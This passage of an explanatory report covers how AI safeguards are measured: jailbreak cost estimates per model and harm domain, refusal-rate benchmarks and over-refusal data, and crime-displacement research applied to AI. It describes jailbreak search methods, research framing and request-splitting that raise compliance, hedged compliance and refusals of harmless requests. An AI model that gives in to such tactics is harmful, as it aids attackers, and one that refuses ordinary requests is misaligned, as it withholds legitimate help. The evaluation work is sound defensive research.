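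The number 103 comes from a standard sample-size calculation for an attacker who wants a jailbreak that works at least 75% of the time. With 103 attempts, the attacker has an 80% chance of accepting a jailbreak that works 85% of the time and a 5% chance of accepting one that works exactly 75% of the time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs 5 cents, a tenth of 1,000 candidates pass the quick screen, *W* is 20 and *R* is 2. The attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate on average and must test 1,000 / 20 × 2 = 100 candidates. The expected cost is 0.05 × 17.5 × 100 = $87.50. Without the quick screen, each candidate would need 103 attempts, raising the cost to $515 if nothing else changed.

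For the real models, the estimated cost of the first universal jailbreak, with screening, is:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

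Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain at $24 per jailbreak, but among its four broken domains, it is the one where the first jailbreak costs the most. The correction for near-duplicates could explain this, as could the estimate's discount for jailbreaks that only just qualify. Either way, the $24 figure is a poor guide to which of Grok's domains needs work most urgently. Both methods rank the models in the same order.

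The entries with a ">" need a different calculation. When no candidate works, *W* is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead set *W* to the largest expected number of successes that would still leave at least a 5% chance of seeing none. That number is −ln(0.05), or about 3, since the chance of seeing none when 3 are expected is e⁻³, or about 5%. With 1,000 failed candidates, an attacker would have to go through about 334 on average to find one that works, which the team estimates would cost $14,200.

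The estimate depends on how much the team searched as well as on the safeguards. Grok's biological domain has the same $14,200 estimate as Fable 5's, but the two may not be equally strong. Testing twice as many candidates without success would double N / W and raise the bound, even if the models stayed the same. The bound also applies to average spending, so even if it is correct, a lucky attacker could find a working candidate on the first try.

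The dollar amounts are much less certain than the ranking of the models. Without the quick screen, the estimate rises from $102 to $719 for Grok's chemical domain and from $581 to about $6,200 for Gemini's cyber domain. Timm and colleagues call a cost under $500 weak and one over $5,000 strong, so Gemini's cyber safeguard goes from moderate to strong if the attacker searches less efficiently. When the team varied its other assumptions, Grok was always the cheapest to break and Gemini the next cheapest.

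### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI tested only attacks fixed in advance. It excluded adaptive methods, in which an attacker repeatedly queries a model and adjusts the attack to its responses, because they would have been too expensive to run on this scale. Timm and colleagues note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore most likely to change under a broader test. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's cyber safeguards weeks earlier, so it had at least one weakness that FAR.AI's tests might have missed. For the same reason, FAR.AI presents its accompanying Minimal Standard for Safeguards as a common floor. Failing it shows that a model lacks defences already in use elsewhere, but passing doesn't show that the model is secure.

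The prices also apply only to an attacker who already has the team's tools. They include the model's usage fees, but not the work of building the tools or the risk of losing an account after sending hundreds of harmful requests. A real attacker could pay far more to find a jailbreak, or almost nothing to copy an existing one. The UK AI Security Institute's 10-minute result came from an attack that someone else had already published. Once a jailbreak is public, protection depends on how quickly the developer fixes the weakness, regardless of how much the jailbreak originally cost to find.

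The effort a jailbreak takes does not measure how much it helps an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum has proposed grading jailbreaks by the capability they unlock, their scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, November 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Under this scheme, a jailbreak that takes little effort but produces useless answers would get a low grade.

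Timm and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct or how much uplift they would give. Earlier research found that jailbreaking can make a model's answers worse, but the team cites newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable. The UK AI Security Institute likewise reports that the information its jailbreaks extract is almost as accurate as information from a similar model without safeguards. The Institute warns that compliance may still not indicate risk, because accurate information may be of little use to someone who can't follow it.

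A model can also be easy to misuse but less useful to an attacker than its better-protected rivals. NIST, the US standards agency, published a joint American and British evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose safeguards don't stop it from helping to develop cyber exploits. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. An attacker choosing between them would have to weigh the weaker safeguards against the weaker help, and the effort needed to jailbreak a model measures only the strength of its safeguards.

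### Newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in the July results, and FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, includes newer models. It reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, added in November 2026, the chance was 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% for chemical misuse.

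These percentages give a rough measure of effort. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 on average to get one chemical answer from Gemini 4 Neon and about 71 from GPT-6.2 Astra. But a single break is much easier than a jailbreak that works on three-quarters of a domain, so these numbers can't be added to FAR.AI's price list. They also don't show whether Google has evened out its protection between biology and chemistry. Gemini 3.1 Pro was far harder to jailbreak universally in biology than in chemistry, while Gemini 4 Neon has nearly the same break rate in both. That could mean stronger chemical safeguards, weaker biological ones, or that a rate per attempt doesn't capture the difference.

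## Measuring refusals across a wider range of harms

Estimates in expert hours or dollars exist mainly for weapons and cyberattacks. For fraud, harassment, defamation and most other harms, the usual evidence is a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Refusal rates are easy to measure, because a tester only has to send a fixed list of requests and count the refusals. They don't show how hard the refusals are to get around, but they can reveal gaps in areas where nobody has searched for jailbreaks.

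### Terrorism beyond the best-known weapons

Tech Against Terrorism is a London nonprofit that helps governments and technology companies disrupt terrorist activity online. In July 2026 it published a benchmark of 27 models, announced in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026). It sent the models almost 2,500 requests based on real terrorist use cases, each a single question in English with no jailbreak or follow-up.

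The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, labeled "hedged compliance" in the benchmark, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway. A grader that only looks for phrases like "I can't help with that" would probably count those responses as refusals. Around a third of all responses gave usable uplift beyond what a web search easily finds. Roughly a quarter of the 43% that were not full refusals therefore seem to have been no more useful than a search.

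The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and buying firearms. The chemical figure is surprising because chemical weapons are among the few harms that companies single out in their frameworks. The choice of models probably explains much of it. Of the 27 models, 23 were open-weight, and some were small. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered almost none of FAR.AI's requests, including chemical ones, without a jailbreak. Questions about improvised weapons may also be too unlike the material developers used to train their safeguards.

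Third parties had deliberately removed the safeguards from two of the 27 models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, excluding these two would raise the full-refusal rate from 57% to about 61%. The pooled rate therefore depends heavily on which models the tester included. The ranking didn't depend only on whether a model's weights were open. Anthropic's Claude and the open-weight Falcon3 ranked safest, while two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest apart from the two without safeguards.

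When Tech Against Terrorism presented an identical request as research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. Some people who say they are researchers are telling the truth, so not all of the extra answers are mistakes. But a safeguard that depends on what users say about themselves gives little protection against anyone willing to lie.

The benchmark covered only 26 of the about 150 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation has listed. Nobody knows yet how the models would do on the rest.

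### Fourteen categories in one test

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, mainly studied how models word their refusals, but they also published each model's refusal rates in 14 categories of harm. They sent 12 models 200 requests from two existing collections, one built for safety testing and one of real conversations with chatbots. They tested four of the models both with and without extended reasoning, giving 16 sets of results. An automated judge recorded whether each response delivered what the user asked for. Responses that offered a safer alternative instead counted as non-compliance, so the measure is slightly broader than outright refusal.

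Pooled across models, non-compliance was 95% for violent crimes and 92% for sex-related crimes, but only 47% for specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions. The range within a single model could be wider still. These are the figures for three of the models in seven of the categories:

| Category | GPT-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 100% | 100% | 92% |
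| Non-violent crimes | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Code interpreter abuse | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 89% | 50% | 75% |
| Elections | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Defamation | 83% | 92% | 17% |
| Specialised advice | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| All 14 categories | 88% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same overall refusal rate, but Claude's is much lower for weapons. The test included only ten weapons requests, which is too few to conclude that Anthropic neglected the domain it claims to guard most heavily. A model that refuses five out of ten requests could have a true refusal rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

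The table also leaves out requests that a provider's filter blocked before the model replied. There were six of these for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for GPT-5.3. If all six were weapons requests, the model received only four of the ten weapons requests and answered two, so the whole system stopped eight. Li and colleagues don't categorize the blocked requests, but weapons is a likely category, given where Anthropic has concentrated its filters. The table therefore mostly measures refusal training and understates protection wherever a developer relies on filters.

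Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 17% of defamation requests and 92% of violent crime requests. With about a dozen requests in each category, that gap is far too large to be chance. Filters don't explain it either, since counting every blocked request as a refusal would raise Gemini's overall refusal rate only from 61% to about 65%.

### What an average hides

An overall refusal rate weights each category by its number of requests in the test. In Li and colleagues' set, 50 of the 200 requests concern sexual content or child sexual exploitation, and 10 concern weapons. If a model that refused every weapons request started answering all of them, its overall refusal rate would fall by only five percentage points.

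Giving every category equal weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose two models, X and Y, receive the same harmful requests every month and have the refusal rates below. All the numbers are invented, and "harm" is the average damage per answered request.

| Category | Requests | Harm per answer | X refuses | Y refuses | Harm from X | Harm from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 10 | 100 | 95% | 60% | 50 | 400 |
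| Fraud | 500 | 1 | 75% | 85% | 125 | 75 |
| Insults | 1,000 | 0.1 | 70% | 95% | 30 | 5 |
| Average or total | | | 80% | 80% | 205 | 480 |

Both models refuse 80% of requests on average, and Y does better in two of the three categories, yet it causes more than twice as much harm. Almost all the difference in harm comes from four answered weapons requests.

The ranking depends on the assumed harm as well as on the refusal rates. If each answered fraud request did 6.5 units of harm instead of 1, the two models would be equally harmful, and above that X would be worse. Someone who thinks developers underrate fraud could accept every refusal rate in the table and still prefer Y. A refusal audit can't settle that disagreement, because it doesn't measure how many people make each kind of request or what happens when they get an answer.

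For the same reason, specialised advice isn't necessarily the first category to fix just because it came last in Li and colleagues' audit.

### Mild requests and serious ones

Categories also differ in how harmful their test requests are. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as assistants for smart glasses, which capture the wearer's view. Its 2,902 test cases combine short first-person videos with harmful spoken questions and are sorted into six types of harm: physical, psychological, financial, sexual, societal and privacy.

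Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 had by far the lowest rate of unsafe responses, at 15.9%, but it was disproportionately weak on psychological harm. The same pattern was stronger in Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had an unsafe rate of about 30% for physical harm, about 75% for psychological harm and 57.7% overall. The overall rate is a good reason to prefer Muse Spark to Gemini, but it doesn't show where Muse Spark's remaining failures were concentrated.

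Part of the gap between categories probably comes from differences in the requests. In one published example of psychological harm, a user wants a caption that will get their own video mocked. In an example of societal harm, a driver asks whether it's fine to skip the logbook for a company car just once. In an example of physical harm, a user asks about the most vulnerable spot on another person's body. A model that refuses only the last of these is not obviously badly protected, but it would look weak on two kinds of harm in the table. Other psychological examples are nastier, including a veiled threat to someone in the room, so the weakness may well be real, but judging its size requires looking at the requests as well as the percentages.

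Han and colleagues also asked each model, separately, what the user intended to do and who might be hurt. Gemini 3 Flash identified the intended action and the harm in 71% of cases, but still gave an unsafe response in half of those. The open-weight models mostly failed earlier, answering harmful requests without identifying the harm. The two kinds of failure look the same in a refusal table but probably need different fixes. More refusal training might fix the first, but it would help less when a model can't tell that a request is harmful.

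### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would score 100% on every test so far. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, therefore measured over-refusal alongside unsafe answers in 21 open-weight models. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.032. Four of the smaller models show how different the combinations can be:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests given an unsafe answer |
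|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata, a model from India, refused two-fifths of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both, so safety doesn't necessarily require over-refusal, at least for requests without a jailbreak. These are small models and several are years old, so their individual scores are weak evidence about current leading systems.

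Alarming words often seem to cause over-refusal. When asked how to "kill" a Python process (stop a running program), Llama-2 replied that it couldn't give advice on harming any living being. Similarly, a model's refusal rate for cybercrime could rise because it refuses more requests with technical vocabulary, without getting any better at spotting crime. The simplest way to check is to compare its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests on the same topic.

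Protection can also vary with the group a request targets. Hasan and Biswas tested models with hateful and innocuous prompts about different demographic groups. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of the innocuous prompts about Jewish people and 12% of those about Latinos. The highest rate of unsafe answers for any model and group was 9%, from Airavata on prompts about people with mental disabilities. Hasan and Biswas conclude that models generally protect prominent racial and religious groups better than disabled people, and suggest that safety training data may contain too few examples of attacks on disabled people.

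Their numbers are better evidence of uneven protection than of that particular order. DeepSeek-R1-7B's worst result, for prompts about Jewish people, was only 0.59%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates they discuss run from 0.04% to 0.20%, which is too low to support a ranking. The large gap is in a weaker, regional model. A single "hate" category would still hide that gap, so a developer who wants to find such gaps has to report results by target.

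### Who decides what counts as harmful

Because there are thousands of responses to grade, most researchers use another AI system to grade them. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever their automated judge had been built to detect.

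Eight automated judges scored the same 1,040 responses from a jailbreak test of two older Llama models. The jailbreak's measured success rate on a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge. All eight agreed on 928 responses, nearly all of them failed jailbreaks, so the entire spread came from the other 112.

The mistakes depended on the kind of harm. A widely used classifier from the HarmBench benchmark missed many successful requests for misinformation, such as fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation tool also missed many of these because it has no misinformation category. It flagged dozens of refusals as harmful too, mostly because they mentioned bombs or other weapons. A table built with that tool could make a model look worse on weapons and better on misinformation than it is.

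The two judges even disagreed about which model was weaker:

| Judge | Llama-2 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |

The human labels show little difference between the models, though they come from one person applying one written standard. That standard counted instructions for weapons or hacking even if they wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it was plausible enough to cause harm. This was reasonable, but another reasonable standard would have changed the figures.

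Large differences remained when the judge changed. Wan and colleagues also tested a method that removes refusals by altering the model itself, and every judge rated it at least 58 points more successful than the jailbreak. A 50-point gap between two categories is therefore unlikely to come from the choice of judge, but a three-point gap could. The judge's task also matters, because recognising a refusal is easier than deciding whether a hedged, partial answer is dangerous. Hasan and Biswas' two judges agreed almost perfectly about which models over-refused (r = 0.990) but much less about which gave unsafe answers (r = 0.356). One put Llama-3.1-8B's unsafe rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%.

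A buyer or regulator who can't rerun a study can ask for a few dozen responses from each category and have a subject expert grade them. If the expert and the study's judge disagree mainly in one category, that category needs a different judge.

### Longer conversations and practical help

Almost all the figures above come from single requests, but real misuse can involve a conversation, which can produce very different results. Li and colleagues' audit found a 95% non-compliance rate for violent crimes. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran a test in which researchers posed as users planning violence. Gizmodo reported that the chatbots gave helpful answers to US accounts 76% of the time and refused only 20% of the time. In one case, the researcher made the user's hatred of Jews clear before asking ChatGPT a practical question about a weapon. The two tests used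 different models and requests, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they show that a refusal rate for violent crime means little without a description of the test.

In its fraud study, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute used longer exchanges and graded how useful the answers were instead of only counting refusals. The researchers drew on incident databases and advice from police and policy experts to choose three common crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and scams in which the criminal impersonates a chief executive. For each, they simulated a non-technical individual, a skilled one and an organised group.

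The Institute ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 models. Its summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, reports two scores for each response, using scales developed with law-enforcement experts. *Actionability* measures whether a criminal could use the material directly, and *information access* measures whether the response gathered relevant information better than a basic web search. According to the summary, actionability was low in 88.5% of the responses and information access in 67.5%. Only 5–7% looked ready to use or showed specialised insight, and almost all of those came from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. Splitting a request into innocent-looking parts got more answers, but they still gave limited practical help.

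A low score can mean that the model refused or that it gave a useless answer, and a useless answer is not evidence of a good safeguard. Comparing models is more informative. Models without safeguards gave substantially more help, while larger size, newer versions, extended reasoning and web search made no similar difference. So safeguards prevented some assistance with fraud, even though company frameworks mostly omit fraud.

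The results are a weak basis for treating fraud as a minor problem. The Institute tested only text, and many scams now use generated voices, images or video. The scores also measure the quality of each response, not how many responses a criminal can produce. Someone who already writes convincing scam messages would gain little from a slightly better one, but might gain a lot from holding hundreds of conversations at once.

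## What research on crime and terrorism says about blocked offenders

How much a safeguard reduces total harm depends on how many blocked attackers move elsewhere and what they do next. Criminologists have studied the same problem with burglars, robbers and car thieves since the 1970s. They did much of this work in response to critics who said that locks, cameras and patrols only push crime somewhere else.

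Criminologists call this movement *displacement*. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement*, part of a guide for police, lists five things an offender can change: the time, the place, the target, the method or the offence. An attacker who switches from a biological weapon to fraud changes the offence. One who takes the same plan to another AI model changes only the method, although this also resembles a change of target, as when a thief passes a locked car and takes the unlocked one behind it.

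Displacement can still leave people better off. If a measure prevents 100 crimes in one district and causes 50 similar ones next door, there are 50 fewer in total. The guide calls displacement benign when the new crimes are fewer or less serious, and malign when they make matters worse. Sometimes crime also falls in places or against targets the measure didn't cover, which criminologists call *diffusion of benefits*.

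### What makes an offender switch

*Understanding Crime Displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) starts from the idea that offenders make choices. Each offence has what the paper calls choice-structuring properties, such as the likely reward, the skill and time it takes, the risk of arrest and whether it requires violence. Blocked offenders switch if another offence serves the same purpose without much more effort or risk, but otherwise they may stop. By contrast, if crime came from a deep psychological or social problem, blocking one offence should lead to another.

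*Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) gives the example of brokers who can no longer profit from insider trading. Such brokers are unlikely to take up mugging, but they might try another kind of fraud if it isn't too difficult or risky, or they might become honest.

On this account, displacement is roughly predictable. An analyst can list the crimes that most resemble the blocked one and check whether those increase.

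### Steering locks

British car makers agreed to fit steering locks to every new car from the start of 1971. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) reports that new cars fell from 20.9% of stolen vehicles in a study sample in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973. But the risk to older cars, which had no locks and were close substitutes for new ones, nearly doubled.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49* describes the overall theft rate as roughly constant in these years. But in Webb's national figures, vehicle thefts were 42% higher in 1973 than in 1969, while the number of vehicles on the road grew by about 2.5% a year.

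It is hard to say how many thieves switched to older cars. For every 100 thefts in 1969, there were 142 in 1973. If the sample's shares applied nationally, about 7 of those 142 were thefts of new cars, compared with about 30 if new cars' share had stayed at its 1969 level. Thieves may have taken 23 older cars instead, but nobody knows how far theft would have risen without the locks. If it would have reached 142 anyway, the locks prevented no thefts overall, and if it would have reached 155, they prevented 13.

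West Germany avoided most of this problem by requiring locks on all cars and most motorcycles, old and new, by mid-1962. Vehicle thefts in 1963, the first full year afterwards, were 20% lower than in 1960. (Earlier research put the fall at 63%, but it counted motorcycles in 1960 and not in 1963.) Thieves couldn't switch to older cars, though Webb sees signs that they switched to mopeds, the slowest of which were exempt. By 1980, mopeds and motorcycles made up 70% of the country's vehicle thefts.

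The British locks worked better once most cars had them. In 1973, only 37% of London's cars had one. Between 1980 and 1990, the vehicle theft rate in England and Wales rose only from 169 to 204 per 100,000 vehicles, while thefts of property from vehicles doubled. A later Home Office report, *Reducing criminal opportunity*, also credits the locks with curbing the rise in theft. They seem to have mainly stopped people who wanted a car for the evening. A growing share of stolen cars was never found, which suggests that professional thieves, or owners defrauding their insurers, carried on.

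### Motorcycle helmets

The German helmet law reduced motorcycle thefts, although that was not its purpose. It required motorcyclists to wear a helmet from 1976, but police could not fine them for riding without one until August 1980. Thefts fell only after the fines began, from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 50,000 in 1986. Anyone who stole a motorcycle on impulse had no helmet and was easy to spot.

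Before looking for displacement, Mayhew and colleagues considered what the thieves had wanted. Those who meant to sell or keep the motorcycle would just bring a helmet. That left joyriders and people who needed to get home late at night, whose nearest alternatives were cars and bicycles.

Car thefts rose only from about 64,000 to 70,000, much as they had in the seven years before the fines. Even if displaced motorcycle thieves committed all of the extra 6,000, that would be 6% of the 100,000 drop in motorcycle thefts. Bicycle thefts jumped in 1981 and 1982, but by 1986 there were over 50,000 fewer than in 1980. Part of that drop may be due to a change in insurance cover that gave people less reason to report a stolen bicycle.

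Mayhew and colleagues didn't look at the figures for other offences. They argued that few people who would have taken a motorcycle to get home would mug someone for the taxi fare instead, because mugging involves a confrontation and heavier penalties. That is plausible, but other kinds of theft rose by about 400,000 over the same six years, from 1.86 million to 2.26 million. That increase could hide all 100,000 missing motorcycle thefts if the thieves had taken up, say, shoplifting, so the case against such a switch rests on theory rather than the figures.

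### How often offenders move

Hesseling (1994), in *Displacement*, reviewed 55 publications that had looked for displacement. Forty-nine evaluated a measure that appeared to have worked, and six reported interviews with offenders. Twenty-two of the 55 found no displacement, and six of those 22 found diffusion of benefits. The other 33 found some displacement, which Hesseling concluded was never complete and usually limited.

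That conclusion is slightly more optimistic than the studies behind it. Hesseling relied on each author's own judgement about displacement, and most authors didn't say how much occurred. A few of the 33 studies describe nearly complete displacement. One is the British steering-lock study. In another, extra police reduced crime in a New York precinct, but crime rose enough in a neighbouring area to offset the gain.

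Offenders in these studies usually kept to the same offence and changed the time, place or target. Researchers observed a change of method or offence in only a few studies. Hesseling's explanation is that offenders make the change that takes the least effort.

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as locks, lighting and cameras. Many evaluations checked for several kinds of displacement, so the review contains more than 570 separate checks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results:

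| What could change | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Place accounts for nearly half of the checks and two-thirds of the diffusion in the bottom row, which people often quote to show that diffusion is as common as displacement. Among the other 300 checks, 28% found displacement and only 17% found diffusion. Someone blocked by an AI safeguard doesn't move to another street, so the less encouraging rows for offence, target and method are more relevant.

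These percentages are also shares of findings, not of crimes. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" either outcome. A displacement rate of 26% therefore doesn't mean that 26% of the prevented crime was displaced. Guerette and Bowers could compare spatial displacement with the original reduction in crime in only 13 of the studies, and in those the displacement was smaller on average.

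The evidence is strongest for police work concentrated on small areas. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) found that nearby areas were at least as likely to benefit as to suffer. An earlier review of hot-spot policing, which sends officers to the few addresses or corners with the most crime, included five studies that checked the surrounding streets. None found substantial immediate displacement of crime, and four found possible diffusion of benefits. In a British programme to improve poor neighbourhoods, 23% of the 383 zones around the project areas had falls in crime that suggested diffusion, and only 2% showed displacement.

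### Why untreated targets sometimes benefit

Diffusion can happen because offenders don't know exactly what a measure covers. A bus company in northern England put real or dummy cameras on five of its 80 buses and publicised the cameras on television and in schools. Damage fell across the whole fleet, and most children seem to have believed that most of the buses had cameras.

The effect can fade as people learn more. In 1965, New York put extra police on its subway from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. Robberies fell sharply at all hours but began rising again after about eight months, much faster during the day, when there were no extra patrols.

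Benefits can also spread within a single organisation. A US electronics retailer began counting its camcorders and video recorders every day to stop employees stealing them. Losses of those goods ended, and thefts of portable CD players and car stereos fell too, although the retailer had not started counting those.

### What the reviews may have missed

Phillips (2011), in *Situational Crime Prevention and Crime Displacement*, argued that supporters of situational prevention had been too quick to dismiss displacement. The criminologist Barnes divides the opposing view into two claims, that displacement leaves no overall reduction in crime and that it is inevitable. A few good counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that it is inevitable, and the reviews contain plenty. The reviews are less informative about how much crime moves when displacement does occur.

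Displacement is easy to miss. Most evaluations look at the streets next to the treated area over a fairly short period. Suppose a project prevents 100 burglaries and the burglars commit all of them in ten other districts that have 1,000 burglaries each. Burglary in each district would rise by 1%, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also warns that offenders may move to places with no available data, or to crimes that victims seldom report or police seldom detect, such as internet fraud. It concludes that the published findings may understate how much displacement occurs.

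Evaluators can also mistakenly conclude that displacement has occurred. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* describes a case in Newport News, Virginia, where police closed a street-corner marijuana market and some officers thought the dealers had moved to a nearby corner. The officers had only started paying attention to a different group, who sold heroin and had been there since before the marijuana market opened. None of the marijuana dealers were among them.

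A developer that bans a group of scammers and then hears of scams on a rival's model could wrongly conclude that the ban drove the scammers there. The scammers on the rival's model may have been using it before the ban.

### Offenders with a strong motive

Averages over many crimes hide large differences between people. A project in Finsbury Park, London, used road closures, intensive policing and cooperation with residents to reduce street prostitution. Many of the women working there were only loosely committed to prostitution and stopped, with very little sign of displacement. When a similar project began in another part of London, where the women were much more committed, the trade moved to other places and times.

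Burglars are harder to discourage than the reviews might suggest. In one British study, 128 imprisoned burglars described what they did when they couldn't complete a break-in. Among those who had faced this, 43% went elsewhere and 41% gave up, at least for a while. In a Dutch study, only 4% of burglars said they would stop altogether, and more than a third said they would turn to other crimes. Hesseling cautions that these were unusually committed offenders, so the figures probably overstate how many people in general would switch.

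If a determined offender's first method is blocked, the second may work badly. After 1,300 London post offices installed security screens between customers and cashiers, robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985. Failed attempts increased, because robbers now mostly threatened cashiers with firearms through the screen, and cashiers could resist more easily. The results were worse in Germany, where some robbers responded to bank security by taking hostages, and others turned to businesses such as drugstores and used more violence there.

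Studies of terrorism provide evidence about attackers with a political aim, who may accept very different means. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. US airports began screening all passengers with metal detectors in January 1973. Hijackings fell, but other kinds of hostage-taking, which the detectors did nothing to prevent, increased. When the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell and assassinations of officials elsewhere rose. The detectors may not account for all of the fall in hijackings, since the United States and Cuba agreed in February 1973 to prosecute or return hijackers. Even so, the substitution fits the rational-choice account, because a group that wants hostages and publicity can get both without an aircraft.

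The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo went further and changed weapons. It had money, trained scientists and a wish to kill large numbers of people. Its attempts to use biological weapons in the early 1990s failed. It had more success with chemical weapons, and in 1995 it released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring many others. The group turned to chemistry because biology had proved too difficult, not because of a safeguard, and the two programmes overlapped, so this wasn't a clean switch. But it suggests that a filter covering only biological weapons, like Anthropic's first one in 2025, could lead such a group to use a chemical weapon instead. A successful biological attack, though, might have killed far more people than the subway attack did.

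Card fraudsters want money, and they had a very close substitute for fraud in shops. After British banks introduced chip-and-PIN cards in the mid-2000s, criminals could no longer use a stolen card number in shops, but they could still use it online. According to APACS, then the trade body for UK payments, fraud losses in British shops fell from about £219 million in 2004 to £99 million in 2008. Over the same period, losses from purchases where nobody checks the physical card, mostly online or by phone, rose from about £151 million to £328 million, and total losses rose from about £505 million to £610 million. Online shopping was growing quickly, so much of the online fraud would probably have happened anyway.

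Swedish cheque fraud turned out differently. Forgeries had become common, and in 1971 Sweden made people show identification when paying by cheque. Forgeries declined, and researchers found no move to other crimes among the forgers, who had no equivalent of the website.

### Four questions for a proposed safeguard

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing names motivation, familiarity and opportunity as the main influences on displacement. Together with the distinction between benign and malign displacement, they suggest four questions that a developer can ask before building a safeguard:

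1. How similar is the easiest alternative? Compare its reward, effort, risk and required skill with those of the blocked route. The alternatives include other models, ordinary web searches and human accomplices, as well as other crimes. If one is nearly identical, as older cars were, expect many attackers to use it.
2. How motivated and skilled are the attackers? People acting on impulse often stop. Those who depend on the income, or have a cause, are more likely to learn a new method.
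3. How easily will they find out about the alternative? Offenders tend to choose what they already know. An alternative that takes months to discover gives the defender time even if it is a good one.
4. If they switch, is the new harm smaller? A move from mass-casualty weapons to petty fraud is a large gain. A move to an equally helpful model leaves the harm where it was.

If a filter stops one hosted model from writing romance-scam messages, scammers may turn to another model that writes equally good ones. They want money, and they can test the alternative within minutes. These conditions all point to displacement, and the harm per victim would stay the same after the switch. The filter alone would therefore probably do little against established scammers, though it might discourage someone who was only toying with the idea.

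The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises police to identify the easiest changes offenders could make, then cover those too or at least monitor them. For the scam filter, that might mean working with other developers or choosing a measure that acts later in the scam, such as checks on the bank transfers every scammer needs. Hesseling noticed that most of the measures that showed no displacement covered a whole neighbourhood, city or country.

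### Where AI models differ from streets and cars

Crime research applies best to attackers who might change their goals. Like burglars or car thieves, they would need new skills and equipment to commit a different crime, and an AI model can provide at most some of the skills. Anyone who predicts that blocked bioterrorists will turn to romance scams also has to explain what they would gain by switching.

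This research applies poorly to attackers who only change models. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 48*, displacement of street crime weakens with distance because offenders rarely search far from the places they know. An attacker can open another hosted model in a new browser tab and enter the same request, or even try several models at once. Switching may also save effort, since some providers' models are much easier to jailbreak than others. The 22% of checks that found a change of method is therefore probably too low a forecast for AI.

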